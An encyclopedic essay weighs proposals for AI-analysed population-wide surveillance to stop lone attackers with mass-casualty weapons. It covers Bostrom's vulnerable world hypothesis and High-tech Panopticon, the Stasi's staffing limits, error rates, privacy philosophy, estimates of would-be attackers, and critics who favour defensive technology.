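# AI-Analysed Mass Surveillance as a Way to Prevent Catastrophic Attacks

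## What is being proposed, and what used to limit it

AI-analysed mass surveillance is a proposed defence against attacks in which one person, or a handful of people, could kill millions. Cameras, microphones and data feeds would monitor a whole population all the time, and software would analyse most of what they collect. The question is whether AI could watch everyone closely enough to stop the rare person who is preparing such an attack. For most of history, watching everyone was impractical because watching one person took up another person's working time.

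The proposal is an extreme form of preventive policing, which means detecting and stopping a crime while someone is still preparing it. Police forces already do some of this, such as when they act on a tip about a bomb plot. But criminal law relies heavily on punishing crimes afterwards, which makes sense only if society can survive the crime and fear of punishment keeps most people from trying. Neither condition holds for an attacker who is willing to die and whose first success destroys a city.

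### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known argument for much stronger preventive policing is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy, and nobody knows how to uninvent a technology.

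The main illustration is an imagined history called "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. In the imagined history, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have had no good option. If he kept quiet, others would discover the method, and if he explained to colleagues why they should stop publishing, he would spread it himself. A government could close the physics departments, but the secret would leak or scientists abroad would rediscover it. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but never all of them, and it could hardly eliminate metal. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, many cities are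 destroyed and the survivors live under paid informants, police raids and continuous digital monitoring.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade, so the hypothesis covers catastrophes well short of extinction. He leaves open whether it is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

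The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's term for today's world order, and it has three features:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
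- Motives vary widely. Many actors want money, power, status or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Which of these features matters most depends on how a technology does its damage. In a Type-1 vulnerability, the technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly bring about devastation; "easy nukes" is the model case. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it, as they would if nuclear weapons had guaranteed safety to whichever side fired first. In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the sum is devastation, as in a far more severe version of global warming. (Bostrom also has a Type-0, for technologies that cause devastation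 by accident.)

A weapon that is harder to make can still qualify as Type-1 if each use does more harm. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. In that case, most cities would probably escape. If the same team could instead spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom expects that some group would succeed within a few years. A monitoring system that caught most attackers would save most cities from the bombs, but it would have to catch every attacker to prevent the pathogen's release.

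Surveillance is mainly relevant to Type-1 because the danger comes from people whom the state has not identified and cannot deter. Polluters are easier to deal with because emissions take years to accumulate, the authorities can punish those responsible afterwards, and it does not matter much if a few escape. (Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an invention that lets criminal organisations grow out of control.) In Type-2a the dangerous actor is typically a government, and seeing everything inside its own borders does not weaken its reasons to strike first. Bostrom finds it equally plausible that stronger domestic surveillance would make this type worse, since the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments with firm control over their own populations.

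To address Type-1 vulnerabilities, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device that streams video and audio to AI classifiers. The records of the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, show roughly how far a state could get towards such a system with human labour.

### The labour limit: East Germany in 1989

On 31 October 1989, nine days before the Berlin Wall opened, East Germany's Stasi had 91,015 full-time employees, according to Jens Gieseke in the Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv's handbook, *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*. It also had about 189,000 unofficial informants, according to the archive's online collection, the Stasi-Mediathek; DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives 174,000 as the earlier estimate. Jedlitschka (2012), in *The Lives of Others*, calculates that there was one Stasi employee for every 180 citizens, compared with one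 KGB employee for every 595 in the Soviet Union. East Germany had 16.4 million inhabitants, so there was roughly one Stasi employee or informant for every 59 people.

Even that ratio overstates the Stasi's capacity. Only about 51 per cent of the full-time staff did secret-police or intelligence work in a broad sense. An internal breakdown from the 1980s that Gieseke reproduces puts 22 per cent of employees on guard duty and nearly 7 per cent on typing. Just 15 per cent counted as "political-operational" officers, or about one for every 1,200 inhabitants. The Stasi assigned informants to the places and people it considered most important, and it observed only a minority of people closely. Its central card file named six million people, about a million of them West Germans, but Jedlitschka notes that some files run to a few pages and others to more than a hundred volumes.

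The shortage of labour shows most clearly in telephone surveillance. *Abhören, Beobachten, Verwanzen und Markieren*, Angela Schmole's 2006 account of the Stasi's eavesdropping department, describes how staff in the 1960s listened on headphones and wrote down calls by hand. When they worked from tape, they had to rewind and replay it several times to separate useful intelligence from talk about family troubles. Recording later became automatic, but staff still had to listen to the calls. By the late 1980s the department could run nearly 20,000 taps at once in East Berlin alone. It had a little over 400 employees at its Berlin headquarters, or one for close to fifty taps, and most of the department's staff were technicians.

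Listeners transcribed only a small share of the calls they intercepted. In the first nine months of 1989 the Leipzig office intercepted 248,325 calls and produced 14,945 transcripts, or 6 per cent. The office in Karl-Marx-Stadt, now Chemnitz, intercepted 444,000 calls and transcribed 10,266, about 2 per cent. Lack of staff only partly explains this, since most calls contained nothing that anyone wanted on paper, and a listener could hear a call and decide not to transcribe it. Still, the volume was rising quickly (Leipzig had intercepted 177,702 calls in the whole of 1985), and Schmole writes that by the middle of the decade the department had piled up mountains of tapes. On one day in October 1978, a unit recorded 783 calls on 14 lines between West and East Berlin. From these it extracted 33 items of operational significance and 92 reports on moods and opinions, and it discovered one planned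 escape to the West.

The Stasi left behind about 325,000 linear feet (close to 100 kilometres) of paper records, along with some 39 million index cards. An archive that size proves that the Stasi collected a lot of information, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone read it. To connect two files, somebody first had to suspect that they belonged together. The Stasi knew about this problem, and in 1969 it began testing data-processing programs meant to sift telephone traffic systematically for relevant material. In *Vom Scheitern der kybernetischen Utopie* (2021), the historian Christian Booß treats its wider ambitions for information processing as a "cybernetic utopia" that failed.

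The other solution was to hire more people, but the budget limited this. Gieseke shows that the staff more than doubled between 1968 and 1982. In January 1983 the minister, Erich Mielke, ordered an end to the growth. He cited the state of the economy, the small generation then reaching working age, and the security risk of having so large a staff. Growth slowed from about 4 per cent a year to under 2 per cent, and stopped only from 1987. East Germany was willing to give a very large share of its workforce to surveillance, but it ran short of money and recruits while still far from watching everyone.

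### What AI changes, and what it leaves alone

Software now does most of the clerical work in that process. Speech recognition transcribes calls as people speak. Machine translation does the work of the Stasi's foreign-language staff, who translated the calls of diplomats and journalists. Models that accept video can describe what a person is doing and which objects are nearby. The Stasi filed callers on cards by telephone number and compared voices against a bank of about two thousand. A modern system can link a voice, a face, a purchase and a journey to the same person across millions of records. A language model can then summarise a month of these records in a page for an officer.

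Using software instead of human listeners saves wages and can also change the order of work. An agency that depends on human listeners has to choose its targets first, so it hears only people it already suspects. With software, it can listen to everyone and then pick suspects from the results. The proposal depends on this change because the attacker may have no record and no known associates.

Better analysis does not solve the separate problem of getting the data. In those nine months of 1989, the Leipzig office mounted 137 operations to install hidden cameras and similar equipment in homes and offices, and rigged 88 hotel rooms. To tap phone lines, the department relied on informants inside the postal service, probably more than a thousand. Many homes had no telephone to tap, and 1.3 million applications for a line were waiting when the state collapsed. People today buy and carry microphones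 and cameras themselves, which removes much of this work. But a person who leaves their phone at home and works in a room without a camera produces nothing for the software to analyse. Bostrom's tag deals with this by being compulsory, and citizens may take it off only where other sensors cover them.

Judging intent also remains hard. A camera can record someone growing bacteria or buying chemicals, but students and farmers do these things every day. A system with months of context will often guess the purpose better than a clerk with a single tape. It has much less to go on when the attacker works alone, tells nobody and does only what a legitimate user would do until the last step. According to Bostrom, how feasible it is to intercept an attack depends on how long the attacker needs to put the weapon to use, how observable the steps are, and whether they look different from behaviour that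 the state wants to permit. These are largely facts about the weapon, which even perfect software would not change.

Finally, the system still needs people to review what the AI flags and decide how to respond. In Bostrom's sketch, the reviewer can question the wearer over an audio link, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. Part of the Stasi's staffing problem therefore remains, but the number of staff needed now depends on how many people the software flags and how many of those need a visit, rather than on how many it watches.

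### Three measures of error

A monitoring system can fail by missing an attacker or by flagging someone innocent. Sensitivity is the share of real attackers that the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent people that it flags. With any given software, if the operators lower the threshold for suspicion, the system flags more attackers but also more innocent people. A system that flagged the entire population would have perfect sensitivity but would be useless, because it wouldn't distinguish attackers from anyone else.

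Precision is the share of flagged people who are real attackers. It determines how much of the work done by reviewers and police leads to a real attacker. It is easy to confuse with the other two measures. If innocent people vastly outnumber attackers, a system can flag nearly every attacker and only a tiny fraction of the innocent, and still almost always send police to innocent people.

That is because precision depends on both the quality of the software and the base rate, which is the share of the screened population that belongs to the target group. The Stasi's listeners were looking for people who wanted to leave East Germany or opposed its government, and there were a great many of both. People preparing to kill millions are far rarer, so software that made errors at the same rates would be wrong about a much larger share of the people it flagged.

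## The case for monitoring everyone

The argument for monitoring a whole population begins with a discovery that nobody has made. Bostrom asks what a state could do if somebody found a very easy way to cause mass destruction and the news spread. With its background assumptions written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Somebody discovers a method that lets one person, or a small group, destroy a city or do something worse.
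2. The method becomes public, and nobody can make the world forget it.
3. The materials are already everywhere, so governments cannot remove them in time.
4. No defence can keep the damage from an attack to a tolerable level.
5. More than one person in a million would use the method.
6. Punishment does not deter these people, even when capture is certain.
7. Nobody can reliably tell in advance who they are.
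8. Civilisation could not survive the attacks they would carry out.

It follows that the state has to stop attackers while they are still preparing, and that it can do so only by watching everybody.

If one person in a million were willing to carry out such an attack, there would have been about 7,700 willing attackers in 2019, when the world had about 7.7 billion people. Bostrom calls the one-in-a-million rate plausible but offers no data for it. He reasons that human motives vary so much that any act, however cruel or self-defeating, will attract somebody. Some people would act from ideological hatred or revenge, others because of a delusion or an extortion scheme, and a few just to see what happened. As partial evidence, he points to malicious hackers who have disrupted city services for ransom, though he expects far fewer people to be willing to use a nuclear weapon.

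If each attack is bad enough, the exact number of attackers hardly matters. Suppose the true share were one in a hundred million, or 77 people. If each could release a pathogen that kills billions, far fewer than 77 would be enough to reach Bostrom's threshold for devastation. If each could destroy only one city, the 77 attacks would be horrific but would probably fall short of that threshold.

The case for monitoring everyone rests on ruling out the alternatives. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic, and Bostrom thinks the resulting stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. Censorship and restrictions on materials both fail in the "easy nukes" scenario, though restricting materials works well against real nuclear bombs. One laboratory's caution makes almost no difference if others continue the work.

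Bostrom also expects little from changing people's motives. He estimates that if persuasion halved the population of would-be destroyers, the risk from Type-1 technologies would fall by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to destroy civilisation with a future weapon. It might take thousands or just one, and he treats each power of ten as roughly equally likely. Halving the population helps only if the number required lies between the old total and half of it. That interval covers about 0.3 of a power of ten (the logarithm of 2). If the possibilities run from one attacker to ten thousand, which is four powers of ten, the chance that the number falls in that interval is about 7.5 per cent.

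The case for monitoring everyone depends mostly on the assumptions about materials and defences. If an attack needs a scarce material, the state can guard that material instead of watching people. If vaccines or air filters can limit the harm from an attack, the state does not have to catch every attacker.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes the system in a single paragraph to illustrate what very intensive surveillance could look like. The freedom tag hangs around the neck and has cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. He treats it as a small step beyond existing devices, such as mobile phones, police body cameras and the ankle tags that some countries use instead of prison. He chose an Orwellian name to remind readers of the full range of ways people could use such a system. Glasses could replace the tag, and either device could also be useful to the wearer.

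The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio. Software uses hand movements, nearby objects and other cues to classify what the wearer is doing in real time. A plotter could not hide by encrypting messages, because the cameras would record everything on the screen and every key the plotter pressed. Other sensors could replace the tag in most indoor spaces and vehicles, which implies cameras in most homes as well.

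If something looks suspicious, the software relays the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex that operates around the clock. There a "freedom officer" watches the feed on several screens, listens through headphones and decides how to respond, from asking the wearer a question over the audio link to sending the police. Only the small fraction of wearers who refuse to stop after repeated warnings are arrested or otherwise penalised.

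These graded responses strengthen the case for the system, because most false alarms would lead only to a short conversation with an innocent person. They suit an attack that takes weeks to prepare, but if the last step takes seconds, a warning could prompt the attacker to act sooner.

The sketch includes some protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and name tags until investigators need them. AI tools and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In a note, Bostrom suggests that ordinary citizens could do some of the reviewing, like a jury. The software would send an anonymised feed to 100 people chosen at random, and the authorities would receive the identifiable version only if at least 10 of them thought it deserved investigation.

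Bostrom does not estimate what all this would cost. He gives a price at which it would be affordable: if monitoring one person for a year cost around US$140, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For 7.7 billion people that is nearly $1.1 trillion a year. (In 2019 this was under 1 per cent only on the measure of GDP that corrects for price differences between countries.)

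Bostrom thinks that at that price the system would plausibly save money even if it never prevented a catastrophe. Many kinds of crime could nearly disappear, and governments would spend less on police, courts and prisons. They could also make punishments milder. People might trust each other more and enter business or other relationships that they now avoid. Bostrom notes that these benefits depend on the system working as advertised. They also depend on the state using it against ordinary crime. But the paper's argument from catastrophic attacks supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, and many ordinary offences do not meet that condition.

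### Preemptive detention and the problem of timing

Bostrom thinks a society might come to accept a Panopticon in two ways. It might do so gradually, as companies track customers for advertising and pricing and governments expand surveillance to stop child abuse, small-scale terrorism or, under authoritarian rule, political opposition. Or a particular Type-1 threat might become so obvious that frightened governments rush to build a Panopticon.

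Without a complete monitoring system, governments might preemptively incarcerate anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, had more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. Such a policy would have some logic, since a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people is an expected loss of 10,000 lives. But at that threshold, up to 99 of every 100 detainees would be innocent, even if the indicators gave accurate probabilities.

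Bostrom expects that after a few major cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter and the indicators identified them all, that ratio would put about 770,000 innocent people in prison worldwide. Bostrom is predicting public opinion and does not say the public would be right.

His notes contain two milder versions. A state could bar people it only weakly suspects from getting the equipment and materials needed for an attack, or it could make only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. Both would spare most of the population, but both depend on a list that includes nearly every attacker. The case for monitoring everyone assumes nobody can draw up such a list.

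Bostrom argues against waiting for a real threat before building the system, because that would take many years, on top of the time needed to win political support, while the warning might come only hours or days ahead. He imagines a leading laboratory publishing a result in *Science* and a blogger then explaining how anybody could use it for mass destruction. He also doubts that governments would act quickly once a danger was obvious. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real threat, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

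Bostrom's compromise is to build the surveillance capacity in advance and hold most of it in reserve. He accepts that this is dangerous in itself, and calls the danger "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warns that compulsory cameras in every home, which the police could activate only with a warrant, might operate lawfully for many years but would still be there if people acting from panic or malice came to power.

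To reduce it, he proposes "structured transparency", in which several independent parties would have to approve the system before it could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a decision. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to such a design, but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might lower the risk of totalitarianism if it took the place of a more reckless one begun in a crisis.

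The timing argument is convincing about hardware, since nobody could make and distribute billions of tags in a week. It is less clear that a system held in reserve would work on the day it was needed. It would hold few recordings from before somebody switched it on, and its software would have to recognise preparations that nobody had described until that week. Current AI models can follow a new description in plain language, so updating the software might be quick, but thousands of officers would also need to learn which alarms to take seriously.

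### Persson and Savulescu on privacy

Seven years before Bostrom's paper, the philosophers Persson and Savulescu (2012) described a similar fear in *Unfit for the Future*. John Harris, a critic of theirs, summarises their premises in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*. They argue that it is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good, that scientific progress increasingly allows small groups or even individuals to harm millions, and that in a population as large as the Earth's, some people are bound to want to. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) go further than Bostrom by claiming that humans already have the means to wipe out life on Earth.

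Their main remedy is moral enhancement, which means improving people's moral dispositions, including by biological methods. Bostrom expects little from this kind of change in motives. Surveillance is a minor thesis of the book. According to Sotala's *Book review* (2012), the book argues that people should be ready to give up their privacy to stop terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, and dismisses any moral right to privacy in four pages.

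The dismissal depends on a narrow definition of a right to privacy, which Persson and Savulescu, in *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement*, treat as a right that other people do not acquire true beliefs about you. They argue that acquiring a belief is not a voluntary action, so nobody can have a duty to refrain from it. They also argue that if knowing everyone's secrets violated a right, an all-knowing God could not be morally perfect, yet the idea of a being who is both seems consistent. Persson and Savulescu (2022) defend the same position against later critics in *The Impossibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*.

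Hauskeller (2012) points out in *Unfit for the Future?* that a moral right to privacy would stand in the way of more extensive state surveillance. Denying the right removes that obstacle, but Persson and Savulescu accept that how someone obtains information, and how they use it, can still violate rights. They also accept that legal rights to privacy may serve the common good. Forcing people to wear a device is a way of obtaining information, and arresting them is a way of using it, so each would still need its own justification.

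Their view of stalking raises a further difficulty for continuous monitoring. They think that people have no moral right against being stared at briefly, and that staring for longer cannot create one. A state may still ban stalking, because a stalker probably plans to use the information against the person followed. By the same reasoning, whether a state may film everyone permanently depends on what it is likely to do with the recordings. Lundgren (2021), in *Why Extending Actions Through Time Can Violate a Moral Right to Privacy*, disagrees, arguing that an act that is harmless to privacy when brief can violate the right when it continues. If so, permanent filming could be wrong whatever the state does with the recordings. Lundgren (2025), in *God and the Possibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, also denies that the right conflicts with the existence of God.

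Persson and Savulescu have defended a hypothetical system more intrusive than a tag. Their "God Machine" is a computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents any decision to commit a morally atrocious act. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they argue that it would leave people with extensive freedom and that the harm it prevented would justify the limits. In their book, though, they call replacing liberal democracy with authoritarian government neither desirable nor feasible, as Hauskeller notes in reply to readers of the review.

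Sotala objects that the book ignores the purpose of privacy, which is to let people do harmless things that others would discriminate against them for. Few people would tolerate a neighbour whose private tastes seemed dangerous, even if the real risk were tiny. Under constant observation, people would therefore censor themselves, and as everyone became more cautious, once-normal behaviour would start to look suspicious. Sotala thinks the resulting unhappiness might easily outweigh the suffering from several nuclear terrorist attacks. This is a serious objection to giving up privacy to prevent a few such attacks, but a much weaker one if the threat is a pathogen that could kill billions.

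Some milder proposals also include monitoring. *Trustable monitoring*, by the transhumanist group Transpolitica, lists it as one of several precautions, along with countermeasures and efforts to weaken the motive for mass destruction. The paper warns that without careful oversight, a state could abuse monitoring.

### How far Bostrom commits himself

Bostrom presented the idea at the TED conference in Vancouver on 17 April 2019. Futurism reported that he considered mass government surveillance necessary to save humanity from its own technology. The following week he corrected this impression in an interview with Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, which ran under the headline *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*. The paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", he said. It observes that a general ability to protect civilisation from black balls would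 require extremely effective preventive policing, supported by mass surveillance, and a way to resolve the worst failures of coordination between states. He had been cautious on stage too, stressing "huge downsides" and "massive risks", according to the transcript on Amara.

Bostrom writes that he will say almost nothing about the downsides of surveillance, partly because they are already well known, and asks readers not to infer that they are minor. Near the end of the paper, he does acknowledge that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and make people bland and guarded. In a note, he concedes that stronger policing could leave civilisation more vulnerable, for instance if leaders with such powers made more foolish decisions.

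He claims that there is a "pro tanto" reason for surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and he offers no judgement on the overall balance. He makes the strength of this reason roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. Even the critical essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* describes his argument in these terms. Anyone who accepts the argument still has to view stronger surveillance more favourably than before, though perhaps not favourably enough to want it.

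Bostrom returned to the subject in 2021 with van der Merwe in *How vulnerable is the world?*, published in the magazine *Aeon*. They leave out the US$140 figure and the 1 per cent threshold for detention, and describe the jailing of a hundred innocent people per plotter as a violation of civil rights. They again decline to give a verdict, and suggest that governments begin with partial measures such as closer oversight of biotechnology. They are stricter about reliability than the original paper, writing that if the technology is destructive and easy enough, "even a single person evading the surveillance network would be completely unacceptable". If 7,700 people made an attempt, a system that stopped 99.9 per cent of them would let about eight through.

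## The case that the premises are wrong

The figure of 7,700 willing attackers is a guessed proportion multiplied by the world's population, and some critics think the guess is far too high. Others accept that such people exist but consider governments more dangerous, or expect vaccines, air filters and better software to keep the damage tolerable. These objections would matter even if the surveillance worked perfectly.

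### How many people want a catastrophe?

In *Who would destroy the world?*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2016) argues that researchers have studied dangerous weapons much more closely than the people who might use them. Torres calls the danger from such people "agential risk" and compares two imaginary worlds. In one, almost everybody can get a world-destroying weapon, but everybody is peaceful. In the other, there is only one such weapon, a quarter of the population can get it, and everybody is a psychopath. The second world is more dangerous even though it has fewer weapons.

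Torres thinks that most terrorists would not use such a weapon. Nationalists, separatists and Marxists want to help a group of people, who would have to survive to benefit. The Islamic State could not rule a Middle East that it had destroyed, and most governments have similar reasons for restraint. The remaining candidates are apocalyptic believers, environmentalists who want humanity to go extinct, and people who, like some school shooters, want to kill as many others as possible before they die. Torres adds negative utilitarians, who believe that morality is only about reducing suffering and might conclude that a world without people would contain the least of it.

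The terrorism researchers Kallenborn and Ackerman write in *Existential Terrorism* (2023) that they know of no violent group that has adopted negative utilitarianism, but they give real examples of apocalyptic and environmental groups. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to start an apocalyptic war, and in March 1995 it killed 13 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway. The radical environmental group RISE hoped to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. All of these groups wanted to do far more harm than they were able to.

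Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people want to exterminate humanity. If a handful means eight, that is one person in a billion, a thousandth of Bostrom's rate. They also think a person acting alone would find it much harder than a group to cause harm on this scale, and that few ideologies could unite a group around human extinction. They judge the risk to be extremely low in the near to medium term.

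But people who want extinction are not the only ones who matter here, because Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of humanity. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) distinguishes four aims: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilisation, setting off a global or apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Achieving any of these could cross Bostrom's threshold. Ted Kaczynski, the American bomber known as the Unabomber, for example, wanted civilisation to collapse but did not want humanity to die out.

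The rarity of biological attacks looks like better evidence that few people have such aims. Olvera reports in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* that only one bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001, has killed anybody. The biosecurity practitioners Olvera interviewed say this is partly because germs make poor weapons. An attacker cannot time or aim an epidemic, so a bomb or a gun is better for almost any practical goal. That explains why people with practical goals avoid germs, but it applies much less to somebody who wants to kill indiscriminately.

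The record is also weaker evidence about motives than it seems, because so few people have had the ability to attack. Two experts estimated for Olvera how many Americans could misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of the research organisation RAND put the number at 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and thought that including the private sector might as much as triple it. Michael Montague, who thought it harder to turn an assembled genome into a live virus and to work in a laboratory unnoticed, estimated 40 to 70. Even with 30,000 capable people, Bostrom's rate of one in a million gives an expected 0.03 people who are both able and willing. We would therefore expect to see no attacks whether his rate is right or a thousand times too high.

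*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives the most detailed estimates, though they rest heavily on judgement. Righetti estimates that, among people able to make a dangerous virus and carry out an attack, about 0.3 per million laboratory biologists with PhDs would try in a given year, compared with about 0.03 per million science and engineering graduates and 0.01 per million other people. These rates are annual, which makes them look far lower than Bostrom's. If different people tried each year, the rates would add up over a 40-year career to 12 per million for the biologists and slightly more than one per million for the graduates.

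Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people can currently mount such an attack, and that the chance of an attack causing an epidemic is 0.15 per cent a year. If AI taught laboratory skills and helped to plan attacks, and nobody added new safeguards, the number of capable people would rise to nearly a million and the annual chance to about 1 per cent. Righetti also assumes that the share of graduates who try would double. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the estimates, and their median for the annual chance with AI help was 0.6 per cent. If people become more willing to attack as attacks get easier, today's attempts understate how many people would use an easy weapon.

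If everybody on Earth had the ability, as in "easy nukes", and only the lowest of these rates applied, about 80 people would still make an attempt every year. The main reply to the first objection is that a very small share of a very large population is enough if a single success is catastrophic. Torres makes the same point about accidents. If 500 people in a population of 10 billion (one in 20 million) each had a doomsday button and a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake, the chance that somebody would press it within ten years would be 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99 per cent.

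The dispute therefore depends more on people's ability to carry out an attack than on their motives. A tiny share of willing people may produce no attacks for centuries if the weapon requires rare skills or a team, but if anybody can use it, even a rate far below Bostrom's leaves a serious risk.

### States as the greater danger

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok sets aside concerns about privacy and freedom and argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. Many of the deadliest events in history were massacres and famines that governments inflicted on their own people. None killed 15 per cent of the world's population, but Tabarrok thinks they are the closest humanity has come to such a loss.

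Tabarrok's explanation is based on incentives. A state that exists to prevent every catastrophe must first stay in power, so it has a reason to treat opposition as a threat to its mission. It also has reasons to develop dangerous weapons for itself and to hold back new technology, since a static society is easier to control. A government that can prevent a disaster may still choose not to. Most governments could end harmful farm and fossil-fuel subsidies, but they keep paying them because the recipients are organised, unlike the people who lose out.

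The comparison with subsidies is the weakest part of this argument. A ruler can profit more easily from a bad farm policy than from the destruction of the capital. Tabarrok replies that a narrow ruling group might let billions of people die and still be better off. That seems possible with a pathogen if the group has a vaccine, but much less plausible with a bomb that any of its neighbours could build. Rulers would probably want to stop such attackers, even if they also used the surveillance for other purposes.

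In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković worries that repression creates the people surveillance is supposed to catch. Ye Wenjie is an astrophysicist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. After Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, she comes to despise humanity and invites an alien civilisation to invade. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalised a significant fraction of the "apocalyptic residual" of would-be destroyers. Gradually expanding surveillance could then set off a vicious circle, in which repression produces more of these people and their existence justifies more repression.

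A novel can show that this is psychologically believable but not how often it happens, and Ćirković provides no data on its frequency. The effect would also have to be very large to outweigh the benefit of an effective system. If a system stops 90 per cent of attackers, it would have to increase their number more than tenfold before more got through than without it. If it stops half, more than doubling their number is enough. The circle is therefore most dangerous while a state is still building the system, when people already resent it but it catches few attackers.

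The best reply to both critics is that Bostrom's argument concerns what to do if lone attackers get a weapon that could kill millions. Governments have killed far more people than lone attackers have, but no lone attacker has ever had such a weapon. If they never get one, universal surveillance adds a risk of tyranny (which might last, since the cameras would also find rebels) and almost no protection against catastrophic attacks. If they do, refusing surveillance could lead to more deaths than any tyranny has caused. The choice depends on how likely such a weapon is, how many attacks the system would stop, and how much it raises the chance of a murderous government, and nobody has a reliable estimate of any of the three. Ćirković concedes in a note that something like the High-tech Panopticon could prove necessary if humanity is unlucky enough. Tabarrok thinks that building one would probably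 do more harm than good even if people knew that a black ball was coming.

### Whether defence can keep up

Tabarrok's own solution is faster progress. In Bostrom's urn, a later invention can make an earlier one harmless, as a cheap vaccine might do for an engineered virus. Suppose an urn contains only one black ball and its antidote. Drawing them one at a time carries a 50 per cent chance of getting the black ball first, a risk that drawing both at once avoids. If every black ball has an antidote, more inventors working at once make the antidote more likely to come in time, and faster invention shortens the wait when it comes late.

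The argument assumes that the antidotes exist and that inventing one is almost the same as having it in use. An attacker has to release a pathogen only once, but manufacturers must produce billions of doses of a vaccine and health services must deliver them. Tabarrok accepts that the relative cost of attack and defence is what matters: if a virus costs its maker $5 per infection, the defence might have to be a vaccine at $1 a dose or a mask at 50 cents.

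Other people want to speed up defence specifically. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, popularised the term "defensive acceleration" for developing protective technologies faster than those that help attackers, preferring ones that do not concentrate power in a central authority. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection beyond making models behave well and limiting who has them. The same reasoning applies to a laboratory technique that has already leaked.

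Unlike surveillance, defences against a pathogen can work without being perfect. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, the outbreak shrinks once vaccines, masks and clean indoor air together prevent more than two-thirds of infections. If each would otherwise infect ten, these measures have to prevent more than nine-tenths. A surveillance system that missed a tenth of attackers would fail against the same pathogen. Air filters also work against airborne germs that nobody has identified yet, whereas a vaccine usually can't be developed until the germ is identified.

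Software is different because a developer can write a patch once and distribute it almost for free. But a patch protects a machine only if the owner installs it, and some of the machines that need patching run power stations and hospitals. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. Even so, funding for defence is growing. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to make society more resilient as AI spreads.

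For some weapons, though, there may be no affordable defence. Tabarrok suggests responding to "easy nukes" with blast-resistant buildings, or using the same cheap energy to power vehicles that would let people live far apart. Either would mean rebuilding or abandoning most cities, which would take decades, while the attacks could begin within days. Faster invention helps only if an affordable defence can be invented, and nobody can know that in advance.

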